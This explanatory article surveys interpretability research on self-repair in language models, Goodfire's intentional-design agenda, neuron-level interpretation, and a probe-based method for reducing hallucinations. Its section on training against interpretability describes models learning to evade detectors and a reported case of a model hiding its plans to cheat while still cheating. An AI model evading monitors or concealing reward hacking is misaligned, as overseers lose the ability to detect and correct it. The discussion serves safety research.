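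They also traced erasure to individual neurons in the MLP layers. In Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated most for one ablated head often made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect. In the much smaller Pythia-160M, the most important neurons differed from prompt to prompt.

Self-repair may therefore be largely an artefact of forcing a network into states it never normally reaches, though two later controls suggest that there is more to it. Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage in the name task, but removing them didn't reveal the backups. Holding normalisation fixed made the real backups easier to find. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) reports comparable compensation in a vision model, which depended on what the removed block computed and not simply on the size of the disturbance.

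### Spare parts or standing opposition

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, tested whether a "backup" is, as the word suggests, a spare part that switches on after a failure. To do this, they weakened a signal gradually instead of deleting it. They asked four models whether statements were true or false and found one or two neurons in each that carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. They then varied the signal in these neurons on a scale $\lambda$, from +1 (intact) through 0 (neutral) to −1 (the signal for the opposite verdict).

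A spare part should do nothing until the signal falls below some threshold. Instead, most of the later components they tested followed a straight line,

$$E(\lambda) = \mathrm{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

where $E$ is a component's contribution to the correct verdict, "own" is the part that doesn't depend on the signal, and $\gamma$ is the slope. Of 81 components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. In 52 of these the slope was negative, so their contribution rose steadily as the signal weakened. Many of them opposed the correct verdict in the intact model, and the apparent repair was a reduction in that opposition.

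This fits both erasure and copy suppression. It also fits Gong and colleagues' measurements of the eight backup heads, which already contributed 0.57 logits before the ablation and contributed 1.68 after it. Such opposition seems common. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) found that across 18 models, contributions against the predicted token typically totalled seven times the net contribution in its favour.

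Ahmad and colleagues go further and argue that self-repair has a single explanation, but their evidence is too narrow to establish this. It comes mainly from one true-or-false task and from components chosen because their output favours or disfavours words about truth. They found that normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response, far less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate might suggest. The two results may still be compatible, because reversing a signal need not shrink the residual stream as deleting it does.

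Rushing and Nanda favour a broader but more speculative account, the *iterative inference* hypothesis, in which many layers improve a draft of the answer in the residual stream. If an early head completes a task, later heads capable of the same task don't repeat it, but if the early head is missing, one of them performs it. As evidence, they report that the backup heads began copying names when given the input that the main heads normally receive. But some basic heads, including those that continue repeated sequences, don't seem to be repaired, so the hypothesis probably doesn't cover the whole network.

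### Corrections between neighbouring layers

Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found a related pattern in unablated models. They compared the directions of different layers' outputs using cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones. In five of seven model families, the average for neighbouring layers was about −0.2, so each layer partly cancelled the output of the one before. Layers further apart did not do this. In OLMo 7B, the pattern was absent 5% of the way through training and had begun to appear by 21%.

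The cancellation depends on the earlier layer's output. When the researchers doubled that output, the next layer counteracted it more strongly. When they removed it, the next layer often added output in the same direction, much as in self-repair. They suggest that one layer adds several candidate features and the next removes the ones that don't fit the context, but they did not test this.

Self-repair is a response to damage, whereas this correction happens on nearly every token in normal operation. Erasure is a closer match because it also happens in an intact model. However, McGrath and colleagues measured erasure by its effect on the leading answer and found it in late MLP layers, while Patrawala and colleagues compared whole outputs and found the strongest cancellation in the first two-thirds of the network. GPT-2 has well-documented self-repair but is one of the two families without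 the neighbouring-layer pattern, so self-repair can occur without that pattern.

### Repair in larger models

The 70% figure from the Chinchilla-type model doesn't seem to hold across models. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) ablated heads in six Pythia models of different sizes and compared them at the same direct loss of 0.5 logits on the name task. The smallest model, with 410 million parameters, restored about 0.55 logits, slightly more than it had lost, while the largest, with 12 billion, restored only about 0.12.

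Much of the difference came from copy suppression. The suppressing heads normally cancelled an amount equal to about 25% of the gap between the two names' logits in the smallest model but only 5% in the largest, so ablation removed less suppression there. The backup heads still helped in the largest model. When Gupta and colleagues prevented them from responding to a loss of about 0.85 logits, the damage to the output rose from 0.58 to 0.88.

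In a similar test, the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, close in size to the one McGrath and colleagues studied, recovered about 32% of the loss. The comparison is loose because the earlier study removed whole layers and tested the model on facts, while this one removed selected heads and tested it on names. But it shows that researchers have to measure the amount of repair for each model and task, and that a component that appears unimportant in a small model may not appear so in a larger one.

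## How the DeepMind work carried over into Goodfire's agenda

McGrath set out Goodfire's agenda in a February 2026 essay on the company's blog, *Intentionally designing the future of AI*. He describes two aims: *intentional design*, which means using interpretability to guide what a model learns during training, and *scientific abundance*, which means studying models to learn things people don't already know. His examples of scientific abundance are the company's Alzheimer's research and the AlphaZero work that he "was fortunate to play a part in at DeepMind". He doesn't link intentional design to DeepMind in this way, so evidence of any influence there has to come from the research itself.

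### Learning from models that know more than people

Goodfire makes the same connection on its website. An earlier version of its company page, *About Us*, lists "extracting knowledge from a superintelligent chess model (AlphaZero)" among the team's past work, and the later page has "extracting knowledge from superhuman models". McGrath states this influence explicitly, but in the Alzheimer's research the aim carried over much more than the method.

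Prima Mente, a company that applies AI to neuroscience, trained a series of models called Pleiades on 1.9 trillion tokens of data about the human epigenome, the chemical marks on DNA that affect which genes are active. Pleiades can detect Alzheimer's disease from cell-free DNA, the short fragments that cells release into the blood. Its predictions alone don't show which properties of the fragments it uses. Goodfire examined the model's internals and found that it relied mainly on the fragments' length.

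The researchers then tested the finding without Pleiades by training a simple classifier on fragment length alone. Its AUROC was 0.78, meaning that, given one person with Alzheimer's and one without, it ranks the person with the disease higher 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. According to Goodfire's *Life Sciences*, the classifier also worked on an independent group of people.

The chess study followed a similar sequence. Schut and colleagues found something that AlphaZero relied on, then tested whether a weaker network could learn it, and then whether grandmasters could. Here the simple classifier replaces the weaker network, and patients' diagnoses replace the grandmasters. Diagnoses are in one way a better check because they don't depend on what Pleiades predicts, whereas a grandmaster's answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move. Fragment length is also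 easy to state, while Schut and colleagues struggled to put their concepts into words.

But a classifier can be right for an uninteresting reason. For example, fragment lengths might differ between the two groups because clinics handled the blood samples differently. The result from the independent group makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. Goodfire calls the biomarkers the first major finding in the natural sciences from reverse-engineering a foundation model. That seems early, because its *Customer Story* describes them as still undergoing experimental validation.

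The chess method couldn't have carried over directly, because it used AlphaZero's search to supply pairs of better and worse lines of play, and a model that classifies blood samples has no such search. McGrath told The Cognitive Revolution in March 2026 that his co-founder Dan Balsam's team did the fragment-length work. Goodfire has since done related work in genetics. With Mayo Clinic, it used a DNA model called Evo 2 to build a free resource covering 4.2 million genetic variants, according to AI Engineer's *AI interpretability and model research tools*.

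### From layers to features

In the Hydra paper, McGrath and colleagues ablated whole layers but considered this unit too coarse. A layer does many things at once, so the damage from removing it doesn't show which of those things mattered. Goodfire began with a much finer unit, the features that a *sparse autoencoder* finds.

A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rewrites a model's activations $z$ as a long list of feature values $f$, and then tries to rebuild the activations from the list:

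$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e z + b_e), \qquad \hat{z} = W_d f + b_d$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. In the basic version, training adjusts the weights $W$ and constants $b$ to minimise

$$\|z - \hat{z}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises active features, so the autoencoder learns to reconstruct each input from only a few features. Each feature's direction in activation space is a column of $W_d$. A person or a language model labels a feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly.

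The penalty resembles the one that made the chess probes sparse, but here nobody has to choose the concepts in advance. The chess study's matrix factorisation also aimed to find patterns without labels. These are only resemblances, though, and *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) traces the use of such features in language models to two 2023 papers by other groups.

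Goodfire built its first main product, Ember, around access to a model's internals, through what Longterm Wiki describes as an interface for programmers. Users could *steer* a model by raising or lowering a feature's value, without retraining. In December 2024, McGrath wrote on Goodfire's blog that the company and Haize Labs had used steering to look for vulnerabilities in models. The next month, he and four colleagues released sparse autoencoders for two of Meta's Llama models, according to Goodfire's list of posts.

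By March 2026, McGrath thought that separate features gave too fragmentary a picture. He told The Cognitive Revolution that a model may represent numbers along a helix, a curve that winds through activation space. A sparse autoencoder splits the helix into features that each cover a small part of it, such as one that is strongest for the number five and weaker for four and six. McGrath wants to recover the whole helix, because a full account of how a model adds should cover all the numbers it might be given.

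He also had a practical reason. Suppose a developer wants to change how a model behaves for every day of the week. If each day is a separate feature, correcting the behaviour for Monday doesn't change it for Tuesday. A developer who understands the shape that the seven days form together could correct the behaviour for all of them with one change.

### The return to neurons

Goodfire next turned towards studying single neurons. Nick Cammarata, who worked on interpretability at OpenAI before joining Goodfire, published the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* on 15 October 2026. It challenges the theory of *superposition*, according to which a network with too few neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same neurons. If that were right, researchers would need a tool such as a sparse autoencoder to separate the concepts before studying them.

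The best-known example is a neuron in an image model that responds to both cats and cars. It seems to be the one McGrath used in 2024 to explain why single activations are hard to interpret. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape common to both. He attributes much of the apparent disorder in the model's last layer to faults in its architecture and weak tools. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data, he found 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret.

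For language models, Cammarata offers a different explanation, which is that a neuron's job grows outwards from a starting point, so its later uses look unrelated to anyone who hasn't watched it grow. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimated that about 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive and negative ranges, counted separately) have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs. He calls the essay a working hypothesis and says the figures depend on what counts as one job.

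In November, Tigges, McGrath, Cammarata and two colleagues followed with more systematic tests on a newer Qwen model. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations at every step raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. The researchers also had AI agents experiment on neurons and write short descriptions of them. Given a description, a judge model could tell text that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Replacing an ablated neuron's activations with ones simulated from its description repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired this way, at least where the neuron fires strongly.

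The first result shows that the model can largely do without its weak activations. They may still have an effect in the intact model, since the strong activations may partly compensate when the weak ones are removed, much as in the Hydra effect. The 95% figure comes from a fairly easy test, because most random text has nothing to do with a given neuron. The 73% figure is more impressive, since a vague description would be unlikely to achieve it.

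Critics had already responded to Cammarata's essay in an MIT Technology Review article, which *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises. Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the non-profit Alignment Research Center wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of how leading models work internally. Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the big picture. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) reports his view that Cammarata stretches the word "readable" too far. Cammarata said that some people had taken his claims too far, and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

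The November paper partly answers Potts by replacing a hunch with measurements. It does less to answer Hilton, because a label for every neuron would still not explain how billions of interactions produce a model's behaviour. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) adds that interpretability was originally meant to predict harmful behaviour in unfamiliar situations, and that nobody outside the leading laboratories knows whether the findings hold for those laboratories' unpublished architectures.

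*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) provides some outside support. Shone and Dunlap, who did the research in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, found that selected neurons generally detect harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also found that steering models with these neurons works about as well as using trained methods.

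The neuron work is only loosely connected to DeepMind. The Hydra paper left open which unit to study, but many researchers were asking the same question, and Cammarata traces his answer to image-model circuits he and Chris Olah studied in 2019.

### Steering what a model learns

The chess study tracked what AlphaZero learned and when. With intentional design, McGrath wants to go further and influence what a model learns during training. He compares ordinary training to a lottery ticket because developers choose the data, train the model, and only then find out what it has learned.

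His essay gives a simple example. Someone trains a model on arithmetic problems with solutions in pirate slang, so it gets better at arithmetic but also starts to talk like a pirate. For each piece of text, training computes a *gradient*, which shows how to change the model to make that text more likely. To see what the model would learn, Goodfire compares the gradient with the directions of a sparse autoencoder's features. In symbols, feature $i$ gets the score

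$$s_i = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} f_{i,t}\,(d_i \cdot g_t)$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens in the text, $f_{i,t}$ is the feature's value at token $t$, $d_i$ is its direction, and $g_t$ is the gradient in the residual stream. The features with large scores might include some for arithmetic and some for pirate speech. A language model could read their labels and decide which changes to keep.

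Simply deleting the pirate directions from the gradient doesn't work. McGrath explained in the Cognitive Revolution interview that the data still rewards pirate speech and many parts of the model can support it, so the model learns it in a later part instead. This resembles the Hydra effect, but in that effect the later layers respond immediately, with no further training. McGrath doesn't cite the Hydra paper here. His rule is "don't fight backprop" (backpropagation is the procedure that computes the gradient). Methods should change what training pushes the model to learn. In *inoculation prompting*, for example, developers tell the model during training that it may exploit flaws in its tasks, so exploiting them doesn't teach it to ignore its instructions.

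McGrath says Goodfire has algorithms for choosing among the changes, but the essay doesn't describe them. In the interview, he said the company was holding back some results for safety and commercial reasons. The missing details make the central part of the proposal hard for outsiders to assess.

Goodfire's agenda keeps the chess study's question of what a network learns and when, but mostly not its method. McGrath and colleagues trained new probes for each AlphaZero checkpoint, so it didn't matter if a direction changed its meaning between checkpoints. A tool that guides training as it happens has to keep working while the model changes, which the essay lists as perhaps the hardest unsolved problem. A research strategy McGrath learned at DeepMind also carried over. He calls it "forcing functions" and uses the same term for Goodfire's test problems.

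### The experiment on hallucinations

Goodfire first publicly tested intentional design by trying to reduce *hallucinations*, false statements that a model presents as fact. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), including McGrath, started with Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, and about 20,000 questions that call for long factual answers. They used Google's larger Gemini 2.5 Pro to pick out the checkable claims in Gemma's answers and look them up on the web. They then trained probes on Gemma's activations to find such claims and predict which were false.

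When the probes flag a claim, the system prompts Gemma to maintain, retract or correct it. Two more probes score the retractions and corrections, and reinforcement learning trains Gemma to produce ones that score well. Over the first 300 training steps, this scoring cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for having Gemini check everything.

The full system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. For each flagged claim, it generated 32 responses and used the probes to choose one. The reduction has three parts:

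| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The trained model hallucinates less in the first place | 10 |
| Corrections inserted into an answer make the rest of it more accurate | 35 |
| Corrections resolve the flagged claims themselves | 13 |

Most of the improvement therefore comes from checking answers as the model writes them. Only the 10 points come from a lasting change in how the model answers without help, though training also improved its corrections. An untrained Gemma with the monitoring probes and inserted corrections did about as well as the trained model without inserted corrections, which achieved a 31% reduction.

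The probes caught 56% of the trained model's hallucinations. Of those, the model corrected 22%, retracted 36% and mishandled the remaining 42%. Without inserted corrections, it made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, against 63.6 for the original, so it didn't improve simply by saying less. Its scores on standard tests barely changed, apart from a two-point drop on one test of general knowledge. Gemini labelled the training data and judged the final results, so the system could have learned some of Gemini's mistakes, although the researchers also checked samples by hand.

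### The objection to training on interpretability

The day after McGrath's essay appeared, Benson (2026) asked on LessWrong, in *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability*, whether the approach was an instance of "the most forbidden technique". The worry is that a model trained against a detector may learn to evade it while keeping the bad behaviour, so that the model looks safer but is harder to check. OpenAI found something similar when it penalised a model for writing plans to cheat in its reasoning. The model eventually stopped writing down the plans but kept cheating.

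McGrath, whose list of project ideas already included a study of this kind of evasion, agrees that the simplest version of training with a probe fails. If the gradient passes through the probe, it shows exactly how to change the activations to evade the probe. In the hallucination experiment, the probe instead read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processed the trained model's text, and the trained model received only a score. To evade the probe, the trained model would have had to learn wording that caused a probe on another network to give the wrong score, which McGrath thinks was harder than learning to correct its mistakes.

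The results support this for the case tested. Checks by Gemini confirmed that hallucinations had fallen. The probes that supplied the rewards also worked about equally well on the trained model's activations, even though training had rewarded the model for satisfying them. That is better evidence than the continued success of the monitoring probes, which were not used for rewards. McGrath said in the interview that when the researchers trained for too long, the model became incoherent before it learned to fool the probe. That is encouraging, but they had to stop training at that point, so they don't know what longer training of a more stable model would do. He also cited work by FAR AI, a safety research group, which found that some set-ups lead to evasion and that the quality of the probe matters.

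A harder version of the objection to answer is that interpretability should be reserved for testing finished models, as some researchers want, because a test loses much of its value if developers have already trained on it. McGrath suggests using tools that need little compute during training and different, more thorough ones for the final test. He concedes that the tools may share assumptions about how models represent things, so a model that evades one could evade others. He also acknowledges that the solution is still hypothetical.

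In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026), Nanda defends the research as a normal part of the field. He doesn't know whether using such methods on frontier models would be good overall, but thinks it would be a clear mistake not to find out. McGrath said in the Cognitive Revolution interview that nobody should yet use the techniques to train a frontier model, and that auditors would first have to show they could still find problems afterwards. Balsam added that he wouldn't currently use them to make a model less deceptive. Gemini can check a factual claim on the web, but there is no comparable check on whether a model is hiding its intentions, so success with hallucinations is weak evidence about the cases that worry critics most.

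### Other influences on Goodfire

The idea of intentional design did not come from McGrath alone. Goodfire had already called for "deep understanding and intentional design of AI systems" on its earlier company page, and its chief executive, Eric Ho, wrote of "intentionally designed systems" in July 2025. Ho also told Sequoia Capital that the founders wanted people to be able to design a neural network intentionally "rather than just kind of grow it from data". In his essay, McGrath credits four lines of research for its techniques, none of them his own DeepMind work. One is *gradient routing*, which controls which parts of a network learn from which data.

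Customers also influence the agenda. Balsam said in the Cognitive Revolution interview that Goodfire works with organisations in life sciences, finance and government, on contracts that start in the seven figures. Goodfire also sells safeguards that monitor models in use, so training methods that made models harder to monitor would damage its product. The company therefore has a commercial reason, as well as a safety reason, to take the evasion problem seriously.

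In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire as one of four outside groups that will independently evaluate the alignment, safeguards and monitoring of OpenAI's models. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI had also considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. A companion piece reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.
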